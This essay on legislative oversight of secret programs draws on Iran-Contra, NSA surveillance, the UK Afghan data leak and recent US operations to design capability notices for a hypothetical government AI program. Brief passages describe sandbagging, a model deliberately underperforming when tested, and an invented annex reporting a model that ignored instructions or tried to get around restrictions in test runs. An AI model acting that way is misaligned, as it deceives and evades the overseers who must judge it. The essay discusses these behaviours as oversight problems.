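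During those months Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from funding. The congressional committees investigating the affair reported in November 1987 that the sales had brought in about $16 million more than the weapons cost, and that at least $3.8 million of that went to the Contras. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, testified that he had approved the diversion and deliberately not told the president. He also admitted destroying an earlier finding that approved one shipment after it took place, because the document would have been embarrassing.

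Timely notice would probably have caused trouble for the arms sales. The secretaries of state and defense had both opposed them, and any committee would have wanted to know why. Notice might not have exposed the diversion, because an official can only report what he knows, and Reagan, on Poindexter's account, didn't know about it. To find it, a committee would have had to ask where the money was going. Likewise, legislators overseeing the invented program would need to ask who is using the model and for what, and keep asking after the first notice.

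The administration did have lives to protect, but secrecy also kept outsiders from pointing out that the policy was failing. In 1986 the militants freed two American hostages, and kidnappers in Beirut took three more.

In December 1986 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a requirement to notify Congress of covert actions "in a timely fashion" gave the president almost unlimited discretion over when to do so. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring written findings and banning retroactive ones, but it kept the phrase for covert actions that a president does not report in advance. A law requiring reports of AI capability milestones should therefore set a deadline in hours or days.

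### Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. On October 25, 2001, officials briefed four members of Congress on the program: the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. By the NSA's count, officials gave members and staff about 49 briefings up to January 2007, but only 17 took place before the press revealed the program in December 2005.

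Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. That July, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand on the same day he was briefed about a surveillance program (UPI, 2005). He reminded Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, according to CBS News, said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities." He explained that the security rules did not let him consult staff or counsel, a line that emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) reproduces. The blog adds that the program sounded to him like data mining that the Senate was about to stop funding. He was thinking of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project directed by John Poindexter to search huge databases for signs of terrorism.

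Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter and published it only after the program became public. A timeline by the digital rights group EFF quotes the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

The Los Angeles Times article *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* reports that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years and called the release of the letter "a bit disingenuous." Rockefeller answered that he had made his concerns known from the first day. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a closed session of the full committee or fought over the NSA's budget, and the public record shows little sign that he did. But Rockefeller had been asked to judge the legality of a highly technical program without a lawyer or an engineer, so his hesitation is not surprising.

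The executive branch had the same problem because it told so few of its own lawyers. At first a single lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote the opinions that supported the program, and the head of his office did not know about it. In 2003 two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, gained access. Within months they found serious flaws in Yoo's reasoning, and they later concluded that he had not accurately described some of what the NSA was doing. Members of Congress had been briefed for two years without discovering this, but Philbin and Goldsmith had the documents, legal training and time to read.

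On March 10, 2004, the White House called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting about the Justice Department's objections to the program, but invited no one from the department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said the leaders' consensus was to continue the program. Three of them, Nancy Pelosi, Tom Daschle and Rockefeller, later denied there had been such a consensus. Bush renewed the program without the department's approval, and changed it only after several senior officials had prepared to resign.

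So the effective check came from inside the executive, and defenders of narrow notice can argue that honest officials are a better safeguard than legislators. But officials could check the program by resigning because it needed their signatures, and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, had to explain the authorization to 80 or 90 employees to start it. A program whose AI drafted the legal opinions and ran the searches would need far fewer signatures and employees, so its officials would be a weaker safeguard.

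Members also had trouble finding out what they had not been told. Jane Harman, who was the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says in HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* that she asked Gonzales whether there were other undisclosed programs, and he looked her in the eye and said no. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Gonzales had not intended to mislead Congress in his 2007 testimony, although it was misleading to anyone who did not already know about the program. Hayden insisted that the top members had been well informed all along.

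Members of both parties complained. In a letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), its Republican chairman, Arlen Specter, told Cheney that the administration's position denigrated the authority of Congress. His committee writes the wiretapping laws, but nobody had briefed it before newspapers revealed the program.

A party leader briefed on the hypothetical program would be in a worse position than Rockefeller, who knew roughly what a wiretap was. If told that the model completed well over half of several hundred tasks, the leader would need to ask whether the testers chose easy tasks, how often the model cheated, and how many people still understand its work. Very few politicians would think of those questions alone in a secure room.

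### The Afghan data breach

The British government had a more obviously humane reason for keeping a leak of Afghans' details secret. In February 2022 a defence official accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the details of about 18,700 people who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with its forces. The Ministry of Defence discovered the error in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. Ministers feared that the Taliban would use the list to find and kill people, so they asked the High Court for an injunction. On September 1 the judge granted a stronger order than they had requested, which stopped the press from reporting even that the order existed.

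This "superinjunction" lasted 683 days. While it was in force, two successive governments, one Conservative and one Labour, ran a secret scheme to bring some of the affected Afghans to Britain. When the defence secretary, John Healey, disclosed the scheme in July 2025, he said it had cost about £400 million so far and was expected to cost a similar amount in future. Neither government had told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Its chairman, Lord Beamish, protested that the law does not allow the government to withhold material from the committee merely because it is highly classified. Healey had received a briefing in December 2023, when he was the opposition's defence spokesman, but the order prevented him from discussing it.

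Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, wrote of a "scrutiny vacuum." He tried to end the order in May 2024, partly because he doubted that it protected the people on the list, but the Court of Appeal kept it in place. Early in 2025 Healey commissioned a review from Paul Rimmer, a retired senior official. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban already had other ways to identify people and that being on the list was unlikely to be the reason for an attack. He also thought the secret scheme might have made the list seem more valuable than it was.

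The government's caution was reasonable in 2023, when nobody could tell how the Taliban would behave. Rimmer had two more years of evidence. Some Afghans still blame the breach for deaths. Researchers who surveyed affected people for a parliamentary inquiry in 2025 received reports of dozens of killings, though it is very hard to establish that the list caused any of them. The committee could have tested the assumption behind the secrecy much earlier, at little risk to anyone, since its members regularly handle intelligence. Instead a judge did most of the testing, and he had to rely largely on the ministry's own assessments. An American court would be unlikely to bar the whole press from reporting in this way, so a secret AI program there would have to depend on classification, which a judge does not normally review every few months.

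### Fear of leaks as a reason and as a pretext

Executives have often justified narrow notice by saying that legislators leak secrets. Dick Cheney, the senior House Republican on the Iran-Contra investigation, signed a minority report that included a section on the need to stop leaks. When reporters asked him about the surveillance program in December 2005, he recommended that they read the report. Both Congress and the executive leak, and leak counts can't show which is worse. Looking at what officials did after blaming Congress is more useful.

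Both motives were plausible when the White House planned to share less with Congress after the June 2025 leak of the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of the Iran strikes. Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025) reports that the assessment went onto CAPNET, the system that the plan would restrict, late on a Monday, and that CNN had the story the next afternoon. "There's no reason to do this again," an administration source said. But analysts had written the assessment within a day of the bombing, so it had only just become available to readers inside the executive too, and the timing doesn't show that the leak came through CAPNET. Good Morning America (2025) noted that the administration had not publicly claimed that it did.

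The leak also contradicted Trump, who had said the strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said in Truthout's *White House Plans to Limit Intel Sharing With Congress Over Leaked Doc* (2025) that the limits on sharing intelligence with Congress were about "Trump's insecurity" and had nothing to do with national security. Speaker Mike Johnson sided with the president in Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025), promising there would be "a price to pay." Officials had a fair complaint about the coverage, since the assessment was only one early view and the agency had labelled it low-confidence.

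A letter from Crawford and Himes (2025), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Intelligence Committee, is better evidence than either side's statements. Two days after the White House's plan became public, they told the attorney general and the FBI's director that they knew of no evidence about who had leaked. They called for an investigation, promised to review their committee's controls, and said they expected the agencies to keep sharing reports completely and on time, as the law requires. Crawford had no partisan reason to protect Democrats, and he would probably not have signed the letter if the administration had given him evidence against Congress.

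### Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. According to Newsday (2026), Trump said he had not told Congress first because "Congress has a tendency to leak." Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a better reason, which was that the mission had to wait, over perhaps two weeks, for a night when conditions were right, and a warning would have endangered it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the White House briefed some congressional leaders after the operation had begun.

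A leak could have killed American soldiers, so there was reason to fear one. But The Canadian Press' *Trump administration thanks the media for keeping quiet before the strike* (2026) reports that some news organisations learned of the raid in advance and held the story, and that Rubio publicly thanked them. Those journalists therefore knew about the raid before the chairs of the intelligence committees did. Newsday recalled that the previous spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had revealed details of an attack in Yemen in a text chain that mistakenly included a magazine editor, who also waited to publish.

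Officials also did more than withhold the date. Rubio said they had planned the operation for months. Members who had attended classified briefings during that time told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had denied any intention to invade, and leading Democrats accused him of deliberately misleading them. In *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, Rubio (2026) described the raid as an operation against "two indicted fugitives" and said there was no war, which would make his earlier answers accurate on a narrow reading. A briefer on the invented program could similarly tell a committee that nobody had "deployed" a model that was running all day inside the laboratory.

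PolitiFact judged that the lack of warning to Congress departed from law and precedent. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, though presidents of both parties have interpreted those words loosely. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, said in The Daily Signal that Congress should have been told earlier.

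Eight weeks later the same administration handled a larger operation differently. According to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?* (2026), Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight on February 24 about possible strikes on Iran. He phoned them again before the bombing on February 28 and reached seven. The strikes probably surprised Iran less than the raid surprised Maduro, so a leak would have done less harm. Still, the White House had said that Congress could not keep a military secret, and it then trusted eight members with one for four days.

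NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, cites two people who said that lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then in charge of national intelligence, after the Iran strikes of June 2025 and again after Maduro's capture. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking, and the pauses also affected information unrelated to either operation. A capability notice due in one of those weeks might have been held up too. Current and former officials also told Reuters that some analysts avoid writing anything that would contradict the White House. Similar fear among the people writing a capability notice could make it wrong even if it reached everyone it should.

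Employees can take a concern to Congress themselves, but that route also runs through the executive. In May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that Gabbard's office had restricted a report for political reasons. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) reports that leaders of Congress saw it only in February 2026, after Gabbard herself gave final approval. Several members and aides read it and had to hand it back. Two successive inspectors general had doubts about the complaint, and Crawford agreed that it was not credible, so the delay may have hidden nothing important. But a serious complaint would have faced the same classification disputes and needed the same approval.

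### The defenders' best case

Defenders of narrow notice can point to operations in which a leak could have killed people. In January 1980 the CIA smuggled six American diplomats, disguised as a film crew, out of Tehran, where they had been hiding in the homes of Canadian officials after militants seized the US embassy. President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees beforehand. Stansfield Turner, his CIA director, later said he would have found it hard to tell an officer on such a mission that he was going to discuss it with anyone who didn't need to know. Canada was also risking its own people, and a foreign government might refuse to help again if it thought Congress would hear in advance.

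Those who favor telling few legislators can also argue that telling more achieves little. Hayden said that nobody at the many briefings on the surveillance program ever suggested stopping it. In 1950, the congressional committee that knew most about nuclear weapons pushed for more of them. Members who hear a secret and stay silent also give the executive political cover, as in Gonzales's account of the 2004 meeting. If the program later goes wrong, officials can say that Congress knew.

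Speed and danger to life are much weaker reasons for silence about a capability milestone than about a raid. Telling legislators that testers have finished marking several hundred tasks doesn't endanger a diplomat hiding in a foreign city, and the result will still be true the next day. The executive can also pass on urgent news quickly when it wants to. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials, which in its first year cut the average time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. But if officials planned to use the model in an operation, they might reasonably delay telling anyone about a particular target until the operation was over.

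The complaint that legislators stay silent is stronger, though their silence partly reflects how the executive briefed them. Four people who can't take notes, consult an expert or talk to colleagues will seldom stop anything, and any objection they make stays as secret as the program. Even with better access, legislators may do nothing, out of party loyalty or because they approve. But the Gang of Eight always includes four members of each party, so even a very narrow notice would reach someone with a political reason to find fault with the milestone.

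The defenders' strongest argument about an AI program is still that officials can't undo a leak but can always tell more people later. That doesn't settle the matter, because delay can also do harm. If research is moving at three times the normal pace, a month's silence hides three months' worth of progress, and in that time the executive may make decisions that Congress can reverse only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

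### Whether oversight costs security

The political scientist Michael Colaresi asked in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) whether democracies lose out to rivals by letting legislators and the public check secret policy. In what he calls the secrecy dilemma, a government needs secrets to defend the country, but the same secrecy lets leaders hide mistakes or invent threats. Citizens who know this may refuse to support a leader even when the threat is real.

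Colaresi thinks oversight after the event can solve much of this. If a legislature can open the files later, a leader who lies now risks exposure, so citizens have more reason to believe the leader in the meantime. He compared democracies by their legislatures' powers over national security, their freedom-of-information laws and their press protections. He found no general loss of security with stronger oversight. Democracies with more oversight tended to do better in international disputes, and their citizens were more willing to support military effort.

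These are correlations among a fairly small number of countries. Stable, well-run states may both win disputes and write good oversight laws, and a country under severe threat may be both secretive and unsuccessful for reasons unrelated to its legislature. Legislatures also can't always use their legal powers effectively. The American intelligence committees were among the strongest in the world on paper in 2001, yet four of their members who were told about the surveillance program couldn't assess it.

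Much of the case for narrow notice assumes that every extra check makes a country weaker, and Colaresi's findings count against that assumption. They are less informative about timing, because most of the oversight he studied works after a delay, when the secret has lost much of its value to an enemy. He did not test whether telling thirty people within two days of a success would be equally safe.

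## Choosing who is briefed and how

Whether thirty people will keep a secret depends partly on who they are and how officials tell them. Suppose the officials running the invented program have cut their notice to one page, which gives the level the model reached, the month of the test, the planned use and the safety failures. They would probably deliver it in a compartmented briefing, a secret briefing open only to people named for access to that one subject. Someone still has to write the list of names, decide what readers can take out of the room, and make sure a copy survives.

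### The list of names

The smallest group regularly briefed is the four chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service calls them the Four Corners, and others call them the Gang of Four. No statute created this group, but by custom officials brief it on sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, so an intelligence agency with a startling test result would probably think of briefing them first. Block (2020) points out in *Turf Wars* that the law on such activities gives the president no power to keep them from the full committees. Presidents have done so anyway, and Congress has mostly tolerated it.

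Block recounts that in 2002 the White House told only four congressional leaders about the CIA's harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, and that they understood they couldn't mention it even to colleagues on the intelligence committees. The Senate intelligence committee later spent four years and $40 million on a 6,000-page report, which concluded that the interrogations had been far worse than the CIA had told policymakers. The four leaders had other duties and could not have worked this out from a briefing.

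Adding the party leaders brings the group to eight. Party leaders decide what each chamber votes on, so they can act quickly, but Block notes that they lack the time and resources to go through large volumes of material themselves. The two full intelligence committees together have about forty members, though the sizes may change when the new Congress meets in January. Unlike the eight leaders, a committee can vote to issue a subpoena or to write a condition into the bill that authorizes next year's spending.

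It is hard to say how many aides would accompany the members. In 2019 Representatives Susan Davis and Derek Kilmer proposed a public count of congressional employees with security clearances, but the House never voted on it, according to a collection of documents from the Project On Government Oversight. The collection also includes a 2004 Senate resolution that gives each member of the Senate Intelligence Committee one aide of their choosing on the committee's staff. Representatives, whose personal aides can't see compartmented material, depend more on their committee's shared staff.

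Few of these aides could judge a test of AI research, so the committees would need technical advisers. Both chambers can clear consultants, and a senator can borrow one fellow or official who already holds a clearance from an executive agency. The borrowed official could start at once but would later return to the branch under scrutiny. The House does not give its staff interim clearances, so a committee that starts looking for an expert only when a notice arrives may have to wait months. Many people who understand such tests also work for companies that would build the program or hope to. The committees should choose and clear their advisers before any milestone.

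The table is based on an assumption that three hundred people inside the program know about the milestone and a guess that each committee has forty aides who might see the notice.

| Who hears | Rough number | Added to the 300 insiders | How it tends to fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight leaders | 8 | 3% | Nobody has the time or help to follow up | Months pass without a second request for information |
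| Members of both intelligence committees | 40 | 13% | Members rely on officials for every technical point | Their questions are all about China and money |
| Those members and all the committees' aides | 120 | 40% | Somebody talks | Newspapers print the wording of the notice |
| Those members, six named aides and two technical advisers | 48 | 16% | The advisers depend on the program's contractors for work | The advisers never disagree with the briefers |

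For the invented program, the list of 48 looks best. It adds only eight people to a members-only briefing, and those eight could tell the members what to ask. If the Pentagon ran the program, this approach would be harder because the House Armed Services Committee alone has more than fifty members, so a subcommittee would be a better audience.

### Paper, notes and the room

Officials who fear leaks prefer to brief legislators orally. The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes Gang of Four notices as briefings with no written record and no note-taking, and says observers called the early ones "often cursory." Oral briefings avoid the risk of losing documents, as John Wheeler did when he lost his extract on the hydrogen bomb on a train, but they leave no record to check afterwards.

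In May 2009 Congress and the CIA argued over what members had heard about the interrogations in 2002. Nancy Pelosi said officials had told her they were not using waterboarding, but a list of briefings the CIA had just released suggested otherwise. Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the CIA when it had briefed him, and the agency gave him four dates. He checked them against the small notebooks in which he recorded his daily activities and found that three of the briefings had not taken place. The CIA conceded that he was right. Pelosi's dispute with the agency was never clearly resolved. A briefing method has failed if members who attended the same briefing give different accounts of it or can't say what they heard.

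A numbered paper avoids most of this. A security officer brings a fixed number of numbered copies to a secure room. Members sign for a copy, read it there and hand it back, and the officer counts the copies and records who read them. Everyone reads the same sentences, so "well over half of several hundred tasks" isn't exaggerated as senators explain it to each other.

Officials could also change a few words in each copy, so that a quotation in a newspaper would show whose copy it came from. This might catch a careless leaker. But two members who compared copies could argue over the altered wording, and they would trust the next notice less.

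The main weakness of a reading room is that people don't go. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize war in Iraq, members could read a secret 92-page intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to later press reports, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read past the five-page summary. A one-page notice is much quicker to read. Still, the committee chairs should check the security officer's log after a week, because few signatures would mean that most of the committee doesn't know about the milestone.

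Members should be able to take notes, as long as the notebooks stay in the committee's safe. If officials collect and destroy the notes, a member can't compare what the briefers say in June with what they said in December. A one-page notice is easy to provide only on paper, which removes one source of suspicion. After the 2025 leak about strikes on Iran, the White House blamed the computer system on which it shares documents with Congress, and nobody could show whether it was right. The committees could also hear the notice at one of their regular closed sessions, so that spies wouldn't see forty people change their plans on the same day.

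### Questioning the people who ran the tests

A written notice can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose members read that the model completed 248 of 400 research tasks, or 62%. A member who questions the head of testing might learn that the set originally had 500 tasks, and that the testers dropped 100 with unclear instructions, all of which the model had failed. If those tasks count, the model completed 248 of 500, or just under half. The testers may have had good reasons to drop them, but the committee needs to hear those reasons to decide whether the program has passed its milestone.

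A program might also pass its milestone without knowing it. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses "sandbagging," in which a model that can tell it is being tested deliberately does badly. A member should ask the testers what they did to rule this out, since they are the most likely to give a straight answer.

Malik and colleagues rely on this kind of questioning to keep their proposed notices about cyber weapons from being empty. An official can write an empty notice quickly, but it is much harder for several reviewers to describe consistently, in a closed session and under follow-up questions, which records they examined, what they weighed and who approved the result. Malik and colleagues borrow the idea from Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee and add a separate reporting duty that takes effect if the government sends no notice.

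Malik and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own plan. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for legislators to oversee an agency. In "police patrols" legislators look for trouble themselves, while with "fire alarms" they let other people report it. Legislators prefer fire alarms because patrols take a lot of time, and questioning testers is plainly a patrol. Malik and colleagues answer that with a dated notice the committee would know when to question testers, which makes the job much smaller. They admit that nobody has tested this in secret oversight. It seems plausible for the invented program, where a committee would need perhaps two hours every few months.

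The committee should hear the testers alone for part of the session, because they work for the executive and will be careful about what they say in front of their manager. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to have a formal channel for staff who disagree with a safety decision, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would consider the complaint, and a stand-in could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous. Committees could ask to see any complaint about the tests. If the same senior official answers every question and the members never meet a tester, the session is probably of little use.

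### Inspectors and auditors

Even well-advised members won't have time to read the test records, so they will need someone to do it for them. Hastings-Woodhouse looks first at the government's existing auditors. Federal agencies have inspectors general, who under a 1978 law can obtain records, issue subpoenas and investigate whistleblower complaints. If the project took the form of a defense contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could examine it and would report the findings to Congress twice a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, could track the project's spending. In 2021 it reported on Operation Warp Speed, the government's program to develop Covid-19 vaccines with private companies.

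Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has enough technical expertise. She suggests that the government consider a special inspector general just for the project, like those who oversaw Afghanistan's reconstruction and the bank bailout after the 2008 financial crisis. She also wants two teams inside the project. An audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and try to show how the safety methods could fail. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, for instance after training and before staff start using the model.

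The monitoring team would have no part in managing those risks. A 1983 report from the National Research Council warned that people who do both jobs may let their preferences distort the estimates, but it did not recommend separate staff, since the two groups might then stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separating them, with weekly meetings to keep them in touch.

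None of this automatically notifies legislators. The two internal teams would serve the project, so Congress would need a legal right to their reports. An inspector general already reports to Congress but is easier to obstruct than the 1978 law suggests. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A defense secretary can also stop an audit on national security grounds, although Congress must then hear about it.

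A special inspector would still be worth having in the invented case. The program could send the inspector the notice and the full test results on the same day it sends the notice to the committees, and the inspector could have two weeks to tell the committees whether the notice was fair. This would add very little risk of a leak, since an inspector's office needs access to the program anyway. Congress should worry if the post stays vacant or the inspector's reports quote only the program's own summaries.

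### How long the list can stay short

Congress has set rules for briefing only a short list of members in one area, covert action. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, would use the covert action law as a model for AI. In a talk described by Carnegie Mellon University, she suggested requiring the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security. A review of her book in Lawfare says she also wants reporting requirements like those for covert action. If Congress takes up the idea, it should examine the terms of the covert action law before copying them.

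Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, lets the president show a covert-action finding to the Gang of Eight instead of the full intelligence committees if it is essential to limit access "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States." The eight must receive a written statement of the reasons, and each committee's chair must receive a signed copy of the finding. The president must also tell the committees' other members that the finding exists and that only the eight have seen it, and give them a general description of it.

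Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or send the eight a new statement that restricting access is still essential. Each new statement starts another 180-day period, and the law doesn't limit the number of renewals. Four renewals would keep a finding restricted for an entire two-year Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) says the renewed reasons go to every committee member, but under the statute they go only to the eight. The other members could therefore know for years that a finding existed without learning why they couldn't see it.

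When Congress created the short list in 1980, it intended the list for "rare" cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the eight leaders would decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' rules don't appear to include such procedures, and members say whatever procedures exist came from the executive branch. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to give the decision to the committees. The White House said the president's advisers would recommend a veto, and the House settled for the Senate's milder changes, which included the 180-day rule.

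*Putting Intelligence Oversight on Stronger Footing*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, reports that the Bush administration kept its warrantless surveillance program from the full committees for more than five years, even though newspapers had published its outline after four. The case shows how long a president may want to limit who is briefed, but not how the 180-day rule works, because the program was not a covert action and began before the rule.

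Defenders of the short list reply that the eight leaders can take their objections to the president or persuade the committees to withhold money. A covert action usually starts with money from a CIA reserve fund that Congress refills every year, and a large AI program would also need a new budget every year. But leaders who want to cut a program's funding have to explain why to their colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* recounts Jane Harman's 2006 complaint that members on the short list couldn't even discuss the matter with colleagues on their committee. Block adds that no statute lets Congress force a president to comply. He proposes turning the eight into a permanent committee with the power to issue subpoenas and sue.

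None of these rules covers a laboratory test, so officials who wanted to limit a capability notice might argue instead that agencies can protect "exceptionally sensitive matters" when they report. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* explains that Congress meant things like the operational details of military deployments, which the committees do not routinely need. The program's training method fits that description well, but the level the model has reached does not, because the committees can hardly do their job without knowing it.

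A drafter who borrowed section 3093 for capability notices should shorten the 180 days, since the program might train two or three new models in that time. The restriction to eight leaders should be renewable only once, unless five of them agree to another renewal, which would take support from both parties. That vote would be easier to defend in court than a veto over the president, because the eight would only be deciding how Congress shares information it already has. If a statement of reasons repeated the previous one word for word, that would be good evidence that nobody had reconsidered the restriction.

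### A copy outside the executive branch

Section 3093 also requires the president to keep a record of which members received a finding, and when, along with each statement of reasons. Congress added that duty in 2010, the year after Graham's notebooks showed that the CIA had its briefing dates wrong. But the executive branch, which gives the briefings, also keeps the record. During the Iran-Contra affair, John Poindexter destroyed a signed finding because it was embarrassing, and he could have destroyed a list of names too.

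Congress should therefore have its own copy of the notice. In 2003, Senator Rockefeller left a sealed copy of his letter to the vice president in the Senate committee's secure rooms. It proved that he had objected, but it couldn't show what the briefers had told him. A better sealed file would hold the notice exactly as members read it, along with the names of everyone who read it and of the testers who answered questions. If the notice leaves out the training method and the location of the weights, one more copy in a guarded safe adds little danger.

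A committee chair from the president's party might prefer to leave the envelope closed, so the rules should let either the chair or the ranking member open it. The GAO could hold a second copy. Each new chair should also have to read the file on taking office, so that the committee doesn't have to ask the agency what it told the previous chair.

Members can also detect a later change to the notice without keeping its text. Officials add a long string of random characters to the notice and run the result through a standard mathematical function, which produces a 64-character code. Each member can keep the code, because nobody can work backwards from it to the notice. If officials present the notice five years later, anyone with the random string can run the function again and compare the codes. Even one altered comma would give a completely different code. The code can't bring back a notice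 that somebody has destroyed, so it only supplements the sealed file.

### Whether a milestone is an operation

For oversight bodies in other countries, the first question is whether the law lets them hear about the milestone at all. Malik and colleagues read the laws behind six oversight bodies and scored each on five points: a legal right to secret material, the power to compel evidence, closed sessions, the ability to publish a finding, and a remit that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six had both a right of access and closed sessions, but several of the laws that grant access to secrets also exclude particular operations. That left the US intelligence committees as the only possible recipient of a notice about a particular operation.

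The researchers did the scoring themselves, so they checked it with three runs of a large language model, which had no access to the paper or to one another. The runs scored the same points plus a direct question about particular operations, which made 36 scores, and all three agreed on 30 of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 on the power to compel evidence. The runs exactly matched the researchers' scores only 53% of the time, and in most mismatches they gave "partial" where the researchers had given "yes." But on particular operations all three runs gave the same answers, which appear in the table.

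Agreement among three runs of a model shows that it reads the laws consistently, but all three could make the same mistake. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't replace a second human coder and that a specialist might read the German law differently. Their main finding is still easy to believe because it rests on fairly plain wording in the statutes.

It may matter less for a capability notice, though, because, unlike an ordinary operation, a test has no target and is over when the notice goes out. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would decide the question instead.

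| Body | Notice of a particular operation, according to the three runs | What would decide whether it hears of a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Whether lawyers accept that the test is an intelligence activity |
| Germany's parliamentary control panel | Partial | Whether an intelligence service runs the program, since the panel does not oversee the armed forces' cyber units |
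| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | No | Whether the program belongs to an organisation the committee oversees |
| France's parliamentary delegation on intelligence | No | Whether officials treat the milestone as part of a current operation |
| Australia's joint committee on intelligence and security | No | Whether the committee can raise it when reviewing an agency's administration and spending |
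| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No | Whether the defence ministry chooses to tell it, since the committee has no legal right to secret briefings |

The British and Australian committees look better placed on AI milestones than they did on cyber weapons, and the American committees lose much of their lead. Malik and colleagues ranked the Americans first because covert-action law requires notice before an operation starts, but a model passing a test is not a covert action. The committees would have to rely on the general duty to keep them informed. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that this duty extends to "any significant anticipated intelligence activity." If the CIA planned to use the model for spying, the committees could argue that the plan was such an activity, and that officials couldn't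 explain it without saying what the model can do. They couldn't argue this if a civilian department ran the program and planned only to build a better model. A law that applied the duty to the program itself, whichever part of the government ran it, would avoid the dispute.

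## Dividing the notice into a public part, a classified annex and a delayed release

A committee that reads the invented notice in a guarded room can't tell voters anything about it, but if officials published the notice, a rival would have it the same day. Officials could avoid both problems by writing three texts: a sentence to publish at once, a classified annex for the legislators on the list, and a summary to publish on a date fixed in advance. They should write all three in the same week, because officials who wait a year to write the summary will know how their decisions turned out and may describe them more kindly.

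The public sentence for the invented program could be this:

> Between July 1 and December 31, 2026, the government tested the AI systems it is developing, on the schedule set by law, and gave the results to the congressional committees named in that law.

The sentence is deliberately bland. Officials could publish the same words if every system had failed the tests, so a rival learns nothing about the milestone. Voters learn only that the tests took place and that somebody outside the executive has the results. That is limited information, but an official who had skipped the tests would have to lie in public to publish it.

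The annex carries the facts that the committees need:

> In December 2026 a model completed 248 of 400 research tasks that the program's developers did the year before. Testers had dropped another 100 tasks because the instructions were unclear, and the model failed all of them. From February 1, 2027, the program intends to use the model to help train its successor. In nine test runs the model ignored an instruction or tried to get around a restriction, and staff can explain six of those runs.

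The training method and the location of the model weights aren't in the annex. The program's inspector can hold those separately.

The summary tells the public later, in less detail:

> This notice is for release on October 1, 2027. In late 2026 a government AI model completed between half and three-quarters of a set of research tasks that its developers had done the year before. Officials told the intelligence committees within a week. The program then used the model to help train a successor. In some tests the model ignored instructions, and the program's inspector reviewed those cases.

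### Annexes that already exist

Congress already divides its intelligence budget into a public total and a classified breakdown. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the director of national intelligence announced in April that the president was requesting $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which funds most of the agencies' work. The committee put the breakdown in a classified schedule inside an annex. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave the same total a year earlier, so the two figures would not show a foreign analyst whether money had moved from satellites to AI.

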